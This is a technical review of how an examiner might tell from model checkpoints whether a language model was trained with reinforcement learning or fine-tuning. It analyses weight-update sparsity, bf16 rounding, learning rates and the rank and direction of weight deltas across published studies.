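DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with RL directly from a base model, with no SFT first. The training ran for more than 8,000 steps, but 86.0% of the weights did not change. In three models trained with SFT, only 6 to 15% of the weights stayed the same.

DPO, ORPO, KTO and SimPO are all forms of preference optimisation. The remaining four models were trained with RL in the sense used here, and their range is narrower, from 68.5 to 86.0%. They average 78%, compared with 86% for the six models trained with preference optimisation. The highest counts in the table come from preference optimisation, so 96% is not an especially clear sign of RL.

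The paper's appendix also weakens the lower bound. It lists another ORPO model, missing from the main table, with only 53.2% of its weights unchanged. The main table reports 86.5% for the SimPO model, but the appendix lists that figure for a different Llama-3 model and 76.4% for the one named in the main table, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

The changes were spread across the layers, with a similar share of weights changed in nearly every matrix, although the normalisation layers hardly changed. The deltas were also close to full rank, at 99.2 to 99.8% of the maximum in the four models tested. In their 7-billion-weight models, Wu and colleagues found that SFT changed much of the output head, while RL seldom changed it. An examiner can check for this difference with no extra work, but it needs testing on more models.

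### Do different runs change the same weights?

Different training runs tend to change some of the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice with different random seeds, and each run changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60.5% of the weights that one run changed also changed in the other, compared with the 36.7% expected if the positions were independent. They then compared a DPO run with a PRIME run that used different data and a different seed. The PRIME run changed 59.1% of the weights that the DPO run changed, compared with the 23.0% expected by chance.

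Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR models that all started from R1-Qwen. For pairs of models, they took the weights in one layer that at least one of the two had changed and measured what share both had changed. The average was 55 to 60%, depending on the matrix, compared with 37 to 47% expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along rows or columns of the attention matrices, in the same places across runs. The models may still have changed these shared weights in different ways. Wu and colleagues found that the deltas of two RL models with the same starting point were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer.

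This suggests testing whether the suspect model's changes fall in the same places as those of a model known to have had RL from the same reference checkpoint. But a model trained with on-policy distillation would also pass. Yu and colleagues found that DeepScaleR had changed 67.5% of the weights that on-policy distillation changed in R1-Qwen, three times the 22.1% expected by chance.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether training only the changed weights would give the same result. They retrained the starting model with the same data and settings, but froze every weight that the first run had left unchanged. The retrained models did slightly better than those from the first run. The average score over five tests rose from 40.3 to 41.9 for DPO, and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 69.8% to 72.2% for PRIME. Most of the final weights also matched those from the first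 run, 94.0% for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME.

Those last figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the frozen weights match automatically. If about 20% of the weights were free to change, as the PRIME run described earlier would suggest, a 90.5% match means that only about half of the retrained weights reached the same values as the first time.

*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026) reports that training a random 1% of the weights matched or beat full RLVR on three models and two kinds of task. Different random subsets all worked, though they had almost no weights in common. The earlier result therefore does not show that RL needs the particular weights that changed, and an examiner should not treat those weights as a distinct structure that RL builds.

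### The control experiment

The most important result for an examiner is a control in the same paper. Mukherjee and colleagues suspected that sparsity comes from the training text rather than the algorithm. The SFT gradient on the next token's score is only 0.05 if the model already gives that token a probability of 95%, but 0.95 if the model gives it 5%. Training on text that the model might have written itself should therefore require less change, whichever method is used.

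To test this, they used rejection sampling on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model wrote answers, a filter removed the bad ones, and ordinary SFT trained the model on the rest. This left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, more than any of the four RL models in the table. A published model that had gone through repeated rounds of sampling and SFT had 69.4% unchanged. DPO changed most of the weights in two models that had not first had SFT on similar data, leaving only 6.8% and 7.7% unchanged. In Tulu 3 8B, which had first had SFT on similar data, DPO left 81.4% unchanged.

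So the count follows the source of the text much more closely than it follows the name of the algorithm. This is a problem for an examiner, because a developer can call rejection sampling "only SFT" with some justification. Whether it is also RL depends partly on how RL is defined. If the model writes new answers before every update, and each gets a reward of 1 or 0, then SFT on the correct ones follows the same gradient as the simplest form of RL. A single round of SFT on a fixed set of answers is further from RL, yet it produced the higher count.

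The paper also tested whether the penalty for drifting away from the starting model or the usual cap on gradient size explained the sparsity, and found that they had little effect. GRPO left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% with neither the penalty nor the cap. But the source of the text cannot be the whole explanation. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes the sparsity mainly to bf16 rounding and the low learning rates usual in RL.

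### Later counts and longer training

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer models with their stricter rule. Three SFT models had 0.6 to 18.8% of their weights unchanged, and 12 RLVR models had 36.3 to 91.7%. The ranges do not overlap, but the gap is much smaller than in the first study.

Their table also includes the two UniReason models, whose equal distances from Qwen3-14B looked suspicious in the lineage tests. The SFT version had 18.8% of its weights unchanged from Qwen3-14B-Base, and the RL version had 68.3%. This supports the suspicion that both started from Base.

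When more models are included, the SFT and RL ranges overlap. Wu and colleagues found 60.4% of weights unchanged in MiniMath, an SFT model that started from R1-Qwen, and 46.5% in an RL model that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Yu and colleagues found 34.7% unchanged in JustRL, an RL checkpoint in which unusually many weights changed, and 29.0% in the SFT model they matched with it.

Longer training is one reason some RL models have low sparsity, the share of weights left unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues followed a PRIME run through 21 checkpoints and saw sparsity fall, then level off at around 80%. Wu and colleagues saw it fall gradually during PPO training in models with 1 billion and 4 billion weights, although accuracy went up and down. Among the models that Zhu and colleagues traced to R1-Qwen, two versions of NVIDIA's ProRL had the lowest sparsity, at 38.4% and 36.3%. ProRL trained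 for more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and puzzles. The three other models, which trained on mathematics or code alone, had 45.5 to 53.8%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for even longer but had 86.0% sparsity by the looser rule, so the number of steps alone does not predict sparsity.

The choice of optimiser can change the count much more. *Do We Need Adam?* found that RL with plain gradient descent changed fewer than 0.02% of the weights and worked as well as RL with AdamW, the usual optimiser.

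### What a high or low count supports

The table below pools the fixed-tolerance counts from Mukherjee et al., Wu et al. and Yu et al., with one entry per model. It omits runs that only varied a setting. It also omits Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Wu et al. list as SFT although Alibaba made it by continued pretraining. The 65% line is based on these same models, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

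| Training | Models | Weights unchanged | Models above 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 13 | 34.7–88.0% | 11 |
| On-policy distillation | 7 | 63.7–83.0% | 6 |
| SFT on the model's own filtered answers | 2 | 69.4–91.2% | 2 |
| Preference optimisation | 12 | 6.8–96.0% | 9 |
| Other SFT, including offline distillation | 10 | 2.8–60.4% | 0 |

A high count of unchanged weights is thus fairly good evidence against ordinary SFT on text from elsewhere, but almost no evidence that the model was trained with RL rather than on-policy distillation. Suppose the mathematics model from the opening example has 77% of its weights unchanged from R1-Qwen. This is consistent with the developer saying that the model wrote the SFT answers and a program filtered them. It is hard to reconcile with the developer saying that people or another model wrote them, and in that case the examiner should ask to see the data.

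A low count of unchanged weights is weaker evidence. If only 10% are unchanged from the immediate parent, that fits ordinary SFT and is well below the figure for every RL model in the table, but an RL run that was long enough or had a high learning rate might also produce it. The developer may also have combined RL with SFT, which would change most of the weights even if the RL changed few. A low count measured from a more distant ancestor is not evidence against RL. DeepScaleR, for example, would appear to have kept only about 3% of its weights if it were compared with Qwen2.5-Math instead of R1-Qwen.

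## How numerical precision and learning rate produce the same sparsity

Many weights that look unchanged in a bf16 file did change during training, but by amounts too small to show up at bf16 precision. The number of these weights depends largely on the learning rate, which scales each optimiser step. Developers usually set a lower learning rate for RL than for SFT, so part of the difference in how many weights look unchanged may come from the learning rate rather than the use of rewards.

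### Why bf16 hides small steps

Near 0.05, bf16 values lie about 0.00024 apart, so a stored weight changes only if it moves by more than half a gap, about 0.00012. If the optimiser adds 0.000003, the result rounds back to the same bf16 value, and the model behaves exactly as before. About 40 such steps in one direction would cover half a gap.

Steps of this size are normal in RL because of how Adam works. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and it changes the weight by

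η · m / √v,

where η is the learning rate. If every gradient were ten times larger, m and √v would both grow tenfold and the step would stay the same. With steady gradients the ratio is close to 1, so the step is about as large as the learning rate. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky prove that the ratio cannot exceed 10 at Adam's default settings. A gradient sequence they built to push it up reached only 6.57. Their RL runs used a learning rate of 0.000003, or three millionths, and the rates below are all in millionths.

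Most training programs keep a master copy of the weights in 32 bits to preserve small steps. The optimiser adds its steps to the master copy, and the program rounds the result to bf16 each time it runs the model. After about 40 steps in one direction, the master weight passes the midpoint between two bf16 values, and the bf16 weight changes to the next value. Until then, the movement exists only in the master copy, which a bf16 release leaves out. Without a master copy, rounding discards each step, and a weight near 0.05 never moves at this learning rate.

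The gaps between representable numbers narrow as weights get smaller, so a typical step of three millionths can change only weights below about 0.0008. In the five models Miahi and Belilovsky checked, 94.8% to 97.6% of the weights were larger than that.

### One update and a whole run

Miahi and Belilovsky trained models from three families with GRPO for 400 steps on mathematics problems. At each step, about 99% of the gradients were nonzero, yet about 99% of the bf16 weights did not change. Sparsity depended on the learning rate, falling from nearly 100% to its lowest point as the rate rose from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps of each run. Separate runs at higher learning rates also had lower sparsity, but training became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. *AuroraRL* (2026) likewise reports that, after an early drop in sparsity, fewer than 1% of weights changed per step throughout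 an 800-step run.

*SparseRL-Sync* compares 32-bit and bf16 weights and points to the same cause, since nearly all the sparsity appeared when the program rounded the 32-bit master weights to bf16. In its GRPO run, 97.6% of weights were unchanged in FP16, which has finer steps than bf16, and 99.9% were unchanged in FP8, which has coarser steps. Sparsity in bf16 varied little across five types of RL, from 99.30% for agentic RL to 99.40%, so it is of little use for telling agentic RL from other RL.

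Miahi and Belilovsky report that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* (2025) that training entirely in 32 bits eliminates the sparsity. An examiner would see this effect only if the weights were released in 32 bits. Rounding both checkpoints to bf16, as the counting procedure requires, would bring back much of the sparsity.

All these figures except the last describe single updates, but an examiner usually has only the checkpoints from before and after a whole run. If each update changed a fresh random 0.6% of the weights, only about 9% would remain unchanged after 400 updates. Whole RL runs leave far more than that unchanged, partly because the same weights keep changing. In *SparseRL-Sync*, by the tenth update, roughly three quarters of the changed positions in a typical matrix had already changed in an earlier update. Rounding alone would produce some of this repetition, because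 a step too small to change a large weight can still change a small one. Rounding may also explain part of the overlap between the positions changed in separate training runs, so an examiner comparing two runs should compute the overlap expected by chance separately for weights of each size.

The other reason is that steps can cancel. Four hundred steps of three millionths, all in one direction, add up to 0.0012, enough to change nearly every weight in the bf16 file. If the directions are random, the typical distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps and reaches about 0.00006, which is too little to change most weights above 0.016. The median weight in the models above was between 0.010 and 0.018, so about half the weights would stay the same. Sparsity over a whole run depends on how consistent the direction of the steps is, as well as on their size.

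### Adam and plain gradient descent

Changing the optimiser changes the step sizes but not the rewards or the task. *Do We Need Adam?* compares four optimisers in RL on mathematics problems, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001 over the run. The optimisers differ in whether they use momentum, which averages past gradients, and adaptive scaling, which divides each weight's step by √v.

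| Optimiser | Momentum | Adaptive scaling | Unchanged, Qwen3-8B | Unchanged, Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Yes | Yes | 91.30% | 91.09% |
| RMSProp | No | Yes | 86.47% | 86.43% |
| SGD with momentum | Yes | No | 99.99% | 99.94% |
| SGD | No | No | 99.99% | 99.94% |

Adaptive scaling accounts for nearly all the difference in sparsity between AdamW and SGD (plain gradient descent). The proposed explanation is that it enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients, and rounding would otherwise erase those steps. Under SGD they stay tiny, even though its learning rate was 0.1, which is 100,000 times AdamW's. An examiner therefore needs to know the optimiser as well as the learning rate to predict sparsity.

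### Varying the text, the objective and the learning rate

Comparisons of published RL and SFT models cannot isolate the effect of the learning rate, because the models also differ in training text, objective and length of training. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied these factors separately in distillation experiments. They trained students with 1 billion weights to match teachers with 8 billion on medical questions, science questions and an arithmetic puzzle. They trained each student for 150 steps with Adam and ran each setting with three random seeds.

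In half of the settings the student wrote the training text, and in the other half the teacher did. At the start, the student gave its own tokens an average probability of about 80%, while the teacher gave those tokens only about 20%, so the two sources of text were far apart. The objective also took two forms. With t(v) and s(v) as the teacher's and student's probabilities for a token v,

forward KL = Σ t(v) log( t(v) / s(v) ),
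reverse KL = Σ s(v) log( s(v) / t(v) ).

Forward KL is large when the student gives low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, and reverse KL is large when it gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. The learning rate was either 1e-5 or 5e-5.

| Experiment | Unchanged at 10 millionths | Unchanged at 50 millionths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama students, three tasks, 150 steps | 85.3–89.6% | 51.9–60.0% |
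| Qwen student, mathematics, up to 1,000 steps | 92–93% | 63–70% |

Each range covers both sources of text and both objectives, so the learning rate made far more difference than either. In every matched pair in the main experiment, training on the teacher's text left at least as many weights unchanged as training on the student's. The objective had a smaller effect, with reverse KL generally leaving more weights unchanged than forward KL on student-written text. When Piskorz and colleagues tried six learning rates from 10 to 60 millionths on the arithmetic puzzle, sparsity fell roughly linearly as the rate rose. Blending the student's and teacher's probabilities to generate the text barely affected sparsity.

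The result also held without gradient clipping, with Qwen models instead of Llama, and with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁶. Using one sampled token as the training signal at each position, instead of the full probability distribution, gave the same result. With teacher-written text and forward KL, the single-token version is close to ordinary SFT on another model's answers.

Piskorz and colleagues also collected the learning rates used to train the models in Mukherjee and colleagues' original comparison. The three SFT models were trained at 2×10⁻⁶, 5×10⁻⁶ and 2×10⁻⁵. Among the nine RL and preference-optimisation models with a published rate, the median was 5×10⁻⁷, a tenth of the SFT median. The comparison that made update sparsity look like a property of RL therefore did not separate the effect of RL from the effect of a lower learning rate.

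This is strong evidence that the learning rate can produce the pattern, but weaker evidence that the source of the text never matters. The experiment used distillation without a reward, and the students had at most 1.5 billion weights. Most runs lasted only 150 steps, and the mathematics experiment had a single run per setting. Even the lower learning rate was above the level at which Miahi and Belilovsky's RL runs became unstable, so the experiment did not test the range that matters most for RL.

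One step at the lower learning rate is ten times the original tolerance, so a 32-bit comparison would have counted nearly every weight as changed. The high counts of unchanged weights must therefore come from rounding, and they look like the effect of single steps rather than accumulated ones. If the student's weights are spread like those of the 3-billion-weight Llama model that Miahi and Belilovsky measured, one step of 10 millionths can change roughly 17% of them, and one step of 50 millionths roughly 62%. The observed shares were 10–15% and 40–48%. The longer mathematics runs did not show more change, although they used a different model.

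This result is expected if the students trained without a master copy of the weights. Small steps would then never add up, so it would not matter whether they pointed in the same direction or cancelled out. If the source of the text affects sparsity mainly through whether the steps point in the same direction, the experiment could not have detected the effect.

### What the learning rate leaves unexplained

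There is some evidence that steps agree less in RL than in SFT. *Do We Need Adam?* compares the two on coding tasks, using the same model, optimiser settings and learning rate (one millionth). At step 50, the cosine between the current gradient and the running average of earlier ones was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in RL. With a master copy of the weights, SFT steps would then add up while RL steps mostly cancelled, so RL would leave more weights unchanged at the same learning rate. The measurement needs repeating because it covers only one step and 0.997 is surprisingly high for gradients from different batches.

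Sparsity in the published checkpoints does not consistently fall as learning rate rises, either. A Mistral model trained by ORPO at a learning rate of 8e-6 had 76.9% of its weights unchanged, while the largest SFT model, trained at 2e-6, had no more than 15% unchanged. Based on learning rate alone, we would expect the Mistral model to have the smaller unchanged share. Part of the gap may come from the fixed tolerance, which badly overstated sparsity for another Mistral model, and the runs also differed in length and batch size.

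In Mukherjee and colleagues' control, SFT on a model's own filtered answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged. This also suggests that the training text contributes to the sparsity, unless that run had an unusually low learning rate. *AuroraRL* attributes the sparsity to both rounding and training on text close to what the model already produces. Zhu and colleagues add a third cause, arguing that the structure of the pretrained model steers RL towards particular weights. Miahi and Belilovsky tested older text by having the model write new answers only every 32 steps, and more than 98.5% of weights still stayed the same at each step. That result is weak evidence about text from another source, because a model changes little in 32 steps.

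An experiment could decide between these views by starting three runs from one checkpoint: RLVR, SFT on the model's own correct answers, and SFT on a teacher's answers. All three would use AdamW with a master copy and the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps, and researchers would repeat them at several learning rates between half a millionth and five millionths. If the three bf16 counts matched at every rate, the learning rate would be enough to explain the sparsity. If only the run on the teacher's answers had a lower count, that would show that the text matters. A difference between RLVR and SFT on the model's own answers would point to the reward or the objective. To test the role of the model's structure, researchers could check whether weights of equal size change equally often throughout each matrix.

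### When the examiner does not know the learning rate

These results make a high count of unchanged weights weaker evidence of reinforcement learning. In the pooled checkpoints, no model with ordinary SFT on text from elsewhere had more than 65% of its weights unchanged. But the students that Piskorz and colleagues trained on teacher-written text at a learning rate of 10 millionths all had well over 65% unchanged. The mathematics model with 77% of its weights unchanged could therefore have been trained on another model's answers at a low learning rate, and the count alone cannot be used to disprove a developer's claim that it was.

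A developer could reasonably choose the lower learning rate for its performance alone. With forward KL, it gave about the same accuracy on the target tasks as the best settings overall. It also preserved other abilities, with average scores on seven unrelated tests changing by at most 1.3 points, compared with a drop of 11 to 14 points at the higher rate. Examiners should therefore expect to find sparse SFT models whose developers weren't trying to disguise anything.

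A low count of unchanged weights is slightly better evidence against RL than a high count is for it, because RL training becomes unstable if the learning rate is too high. The highest stable rate depends on the method. Piskorz and colleagues used GRPO with LoRA add-on matrices at a rate of 1e-5 to train two of their teacher models for each model family. Long RL runs can also change most of the weights at a low rate.

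The examiner should ask the developer for the optimiser, the learning rate and its schedule, the number of steps and whether training used a master copy. If the developer refuses, the examiner can partly make up for the missing information by measuring how far small weights moved. Near 0.0001, bf16 values are only about half a millionth apart, so small weights show movements that rounding would hide in large ones. If small weights typically moved by 50 millionths and large weights moved about as far, which is plausible given Adam's scaling, rounding alone would hide the change in most weights above 0.016. The examiner can use this reasoning to predict how many weights in the whole model should be unchanged, then compare that with the actual number. If the two agree, the number shows only how far training moved the weights, and SFT can move them that far as easily as RL. If many more weights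 stayed the same than predicted, one possible reason is that training used no master copy, so steps accumulated in small weights but were lost to rounding in large ones.

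## Examining the rank and direction of the changes

The share of unchanged weights depends heavily on how far training moved the model. Deltas of equal size can still differ in how many directions they span and how those directions relate to the principal directions of the reference checkpoint, so an examiner can measure these properties too. Several research groups report that RL produces a distinctive pattern in them, but their comparisons seldom control for the size of the delta.

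### Full rank or rank one

Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL deltas had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. Other researchers report that a single direction accounts for nearly everything RL achieved. Both findings can be right because they use different measures. Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of a delta.

- Numerical rank is the number of singular values above a small threshold, such as 0.00001 × σ₁.
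- Stable rank is (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².
- The energy share of the top k directions is (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …). "Energy" here means the sum of the squared singular values, which equals the sum of the squared entries.

A delta with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has a numerical rank of 101. Its energy is 10² + 100 × 1² = 200. The top direction holds 50% of that energy, so the stable rank, which is always 1 divided by the top direction's share, is 2. Deleting the hundred small directions would cut the numerical rank from 101 to 1 but reduce the delta's Frobenius norm by only 29%.

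Real deltas are less lopsided than that. Yu and colleagues found that the typical matrix in DeepScaleR's delta had full numerical rank and a stable rank of 16, so the top direction held about 6% of the energy. A matrix of independent random numbers the size of the model's query matrices (1,536 by 1,536) would have a stable rank of about 384. The change from RL was therefore much more concentrated than random noise, but still spread over many directions.

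Full numerical rank means little by itself, because bf16 rounding can produce it. If training adds a change of exactly rank one, rounding erases that change in some weights but not in others, so the change measured from the released weights generally has full rank. Stable rank is more useful to report.

### Rebuilding a model from its leading component

The rank-one claim comes from an experiment by Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. For each matrix, they kept only the leading component of the delta, scaled it to the norm of the full delta, and added it to the starting model. On average, the rebuilt models reached 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. Models trained with SFT or offline distillation needed many more components. The paper reports 13 models and ten training algorithms in its introduction,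 but eight models and seven algorithms in its abstract.

The 99% is the rebuilt model's accuracy divided by the RL-trained model's accuracy, although the abstract describes it as a share of the gain. If RL raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, a rebuilt model with 99% of the final accuracy would score 79.2% and recover 96% of the gain. A model that recovered none of the gain would still have 75% of the final accuracy.

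DeepScaleR's leading component has 6% of the energy, so it would need to be stretched to four times its strength to match the full delta. The experiment therefore shows that one direction is enough when amplified, not that RL moved the weights in only one direction. Other leading directions also recovered part of the gain when Cai and colleagues tested them individually.

Yu and colleagues ran a similar test with the top 1% of directions on an SFT model that had started from R1-Qwen. SFT had raised accuracy on one set of competition problems from 29.2% to 38.3%, but the rebuilt model scored 1.7%. A model trained by on-policy distillation from the same start kept its whole gain when rebuilt. But the SFT delta was 17 times as long, so the rebuilt SFT model had a far larger change confined to a few directions. Repeating the test with both deltas scaled to the same length would show whether the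 SFT delta's shape caused the difference.

An examiner needs only the two checkpoints and a benchmark to run this test. If the examiner has tried several scales, a rebuilt model that keeps its gains is some evidence against ordinary SFT.

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) examined the discarded components in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*. Their deltas had one large singular value and a long tail that held almost all the energy. They argue that the tail is not noise because its values decline smoothly and almost linearly. This argument is weak because the singular values of a random matrix decline in much the same way.

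Their tests of the models' other abilities are more informative. In four models trained only with RLVR, keeping just the stretched leading component lowered 15 of 16 scores for instruction-following, general knowledge and safety, by 2.6 to 7.2 points. The tail may therefore protect those abilities, though amplifying one direction severalfold could also have lowered the scores. In a fifth model, which had gone through SFT both before and after RL, three of the four scores rose, including safety, which went from 45.2 to 66.1.

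*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "rank one" in a different sense. Wei and colleagues saved a checkpoint at every training step. For each matrix, they flattened the delta at each checkpoint into a row, stacked the rows, and decomposed the stack. If the stack has rank one, the matrix moved along a straight line during training, but its final delta can have any rank. In three models trained with GRPO, one line per matrix preserved nearly all of the gain, and most matrices moved along their lines at a nearly constant rate. Wei and colleagues extended the lines from the first 75 steps of one run to predict the step-500 checkpoint. The predicted checkpoint scored 71.6% on mathematics problems, and the real one scored 71.5%.

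Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, found much less regularity. They fitted straight lines to the leading components of ten checkpoints and used them to predict the next five. For more than half of the parameters, the prediction was worse than guessing the average. The two groups tracked different quantities, so their results may be compatible, but straight movement across checkpoints is not yet a reliable sign of RL.

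### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues explain the shape of RL deltas by three successive constraints, which they call gates.

The first is a limit on how far each update can change the model's behaviour. RL reweights answers that the model already gives, so one update shifts its output probabilities only a little. Most RL algorithms also clip the updates, which keeps the shift small even without an explicit penalty for drifting. If K is the size of the shift, measured as a KL divergence, and μ is the least sensitivity of the outputs to the weights along the update, then for small steps

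‖ΔW‖ ≤ √(2K / μ), approximately.

The second constraint is the structure that pretraining has left in each matrix. Changes along the principal directions tend to disturb the model's behaviour a great deal. According to the theory, an update with a small budget will therefore go mostly into other directions. Zhu and colleagues support this with a standard bound on how far the top k directions can rotate:

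sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁).

Here θ is the largest angle of rotation, ‖ΔW‖₂ is the delta's largest singular value, and the σ's are the singular values of the original matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has singular values 4 and 2, so the gap is 2. A delta whose largest singular value is 0.1 can rotate that matrix's principal direction by at most about three degrees.

The third is bf16 rounding, which hides the smallest changes and makes the rest look sparse. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared, as would be expected if rounding had caused it.

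The proofs are narrower than the paper's title, which says that RLVR "provably" learns off the principal directions. The rotation bound applies to any small change, including one made by SFT. The limit on behaviour applies to a single update, while a run may contain thousands. Measurements are needed to show whether RL avoids the principal directions more than an equally small SFT change does.

### Angles, drift and principal weights

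Zhu and colleagues use three measurements. The first is the set of principal angles θᵢ, which subspace alignment summarises in lineage tests. Here they lie between the top k output directions before training, U₀, and those after it, U₊:

cos θᵢ = σᵢ(U₀ᵀU₊).

The second is spectral drift, the relative change in the list of singular values:

drift = ‖σ(W₊) − σ(W₀)‖ / ‖σ(W₀)‖.

For example, adding the delta with rows (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1) to the matrix above doesn't change its principal direction, so the angle is zero. The delta raises the smaller singular value from 2 to 2.2, a drift of 0.2/√20, or 4.5%.

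The third measurement concerns individual weights. The examiner rebuilds the original matrix from its top k directions and marks the positions with the largest entries, say 10% of them, as principal weights. Then

overlap = (changed weights that are principal) / (all changed weights).

If the changes fell at random, the overlap would be 10%.

Zhu and colleagues compared SFT and RLVR in three settings: an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with SFT and then RL, a long RL run that started from R1-Qwen, and two UniReason models that reached similar mathematics scores, one with SFT and the other with RL. RL rotated the principal directions less than SFT did and left the singular values almost unchanged. The weights that RL changed also overlapped with the principal weights less than chance would predict.

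Yu and colleagues give figures for a similar set of models. Each figure is the median over the model's matrices, except for the size of the delta.

| Reference → examined model | Size of delta | Stable rank | Overlap with principal weights | Spectral drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math → R1-Qwen (offline distillation) | 11.94% | 82.8 | 9.95% | 2.96% |
| R1-Qwen → SFT on DeepScaleR's answers | 0.83% | 46.5 | 8.76% | 0.018% |
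| R1-Qwen → SFT on JustRL's answers | 0.72% | 27.6 | 8.49% | 0.014% |
| R1-Qwen → DeepScaleR (RL) | 0.07% | 16.1 | 5.31% | 0.002% |
| R1-Qwen → JustRL (RL) | 0.50% | 12.4 | 8.35% | 0.204% |
| Qwen2.5-VL → RL version | 0.04% | 17.3 | 4.70% | 0.001% |

All three SFT models are at or slightly below chance, so these figures do not support Zhu and colleagues' claim that SFT targets principal weights.

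The low overlap in DeepScaleR may also come largely from rounding. Principal weights tend to be large, and bf16 rounds away small changes to large weights. From Yu and colleagues' figures, roughly two thirds of the smallest tenth of DeepScaleR's weights changed, compared with about one in eight of the principal weights. Zhu and colleagues found that the overlap fell further when they excluded principal weights that were also small, which suggests the same cause. An examiner should therefore compare principal weights with other weights of the same magnitude.

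Zhu and colleagues also ran RL with part of the model frozen. The model departed from its starting behaviour most slowly when they trained only the principal half of the weights. Training only the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, closely followed the full run. Rounding could also produce this result, because a run restricted to larger weights needs more steps before any change shows in bf16.

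### The rotation experiment

To test whether the pretrained matrix determines where the changes fall, Zhu and colleagues altered two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base before RL. In an attention layer, the value matrix W_V supplies the content that a token passes on, and the output matrix W_O processes it. The researchers rotated both by the same rotation R:

W_V′ = W_V R, W_O′ = W_O R.

Researchers altered two layers of a model in ways that cancel out when the model runs, like the query and key rotations that can disguise a model's origin. In one of the two layers, they also reordered the attention heads, the parallel units into which the layer is divided. They then trained the altered model and compared the positions of the weights that changed with those from a run on the unaltered model. The overlap fell to chance in the altered layers but stayed high in all the others.

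This experiment shows that the positions of the changes depend on how the matrix is written down. Zhu and colleagues present it as causal evidence that the geometry of the pretrained model steers RL. But a rotation leaves the singular values unchanged and rotates the principal directions along with the matrix, so the experiment cannot show that RL avoids those directions. The rotation also moves the small weights, so rounding alone would make the visible changes appear in new places. Reordering the heads moves the changes even more obviously. Undoing the rotation before comparing the two deltas would have been a better test.

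### Agents trained with RL

Zhu and colleagues also measured six agents trained with RL on web research, deep search, software engineering, planning, online shopping and household tasks in a text simulation. As in models trained with RL on mathematics or code, the agents' principal directions had rotated only slightly, their singular values had barely changed, and their weight changes fell mostly outside the principal weights. Two models trained by preference optimisation, one with DPO and one with SimPO, showed the same pattern.

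These results are discouraging for an examiner who needs to know whether RL was agentic. The measurements did not distinguish an agent that learned through many tool calls from a model that learned to answer mathematics problems, and *SparseRL-Sync* found the same for the share of unchanged weights. Low learning rates may be part of the reason. The names of the released files for the deep-search and software agents include learning rates of one and two millionths, and any method would make small changes at those rates unless it ran for a long time. Zhu and colleagues looked only for the signature they already knew, so a classifier trained on many agentic and non-agentic deltas might still find a difference.

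### PPO, DPO and RAFT from one base

Chen, Shang and Liu compared PPO, DPO and reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) on models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used the same training data. RAFT is SFT on the best of the model's own answers. The researchers measured subspace alignment with the base model separately for each kind of matrix.

PPO rotated the query matrices noticeably, while RAFT, which is SFT on the model's own filtered answers, had more effect on the feed-forward layers. The DPO model stayed close to the base model throughout, and the key and value matrices hardly rotated under any method. The difference between PPO and RAFT separates RL from this kind of SFT, which the count of unchanged weights could not do.

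This evidence is still too weak to use as a test. The overall scores were 0.975 for PPO and 0.961 for RAFT, while two DPO models from the same collection scored 0.957 and 0.992, so the two DPO models differed from each other more than PPO differed from RAFT. The measure is also sensitive to small changes because it tracks only the top 256 directions. By the rotation bound above, a tiny change can swap the 256th and 257th directions if their singular values are nearly equal. Repeating each method with several random seeds would show whether the pattern comes from the algorithm or the particular run.

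### An RL model that breaks the pattern

JustRL, the GRPO model with only 34.68% of its weights unchanged, also fails most of these tests. Yu and colleagues trained an SFT model on JustRL's answers. The two models had almost the same overlap with principal weights, but JustRL's spectral drift was 14 times that of the SFT model. An examiner who relied on drift would have classified JustRL as SFT and the SFT model as RL.

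Drift can't exceed the relative size of the delta. It was about 41% of that size in JustRL, but only 2 to 3% in DeepScaleR and both SFT models. Weight decay, an optimiser setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, could explain the difference, because uniform shrinking changes all the singular values without rotating the singular vectors. If weight decay is the cause, JustRL's delta should point partly opposite to the original weights, with a cosine of around −0.4. An examiner can compute that cosine in minutes, and should remove any such shrinkage before measuring drift.

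JustRL still looks like RL on only one measure in the table, stable rank, which is 12.4 for JustRL and 27.6 for the matched SFT model. But stable rank depends on the length of training. The SFT run's stable rank was 14.9 at step 400, below DeepScaleR's 16.1, and reached 27.6 by step 2,800, so an SFT run that stopped early would have looked like RL on this measure.

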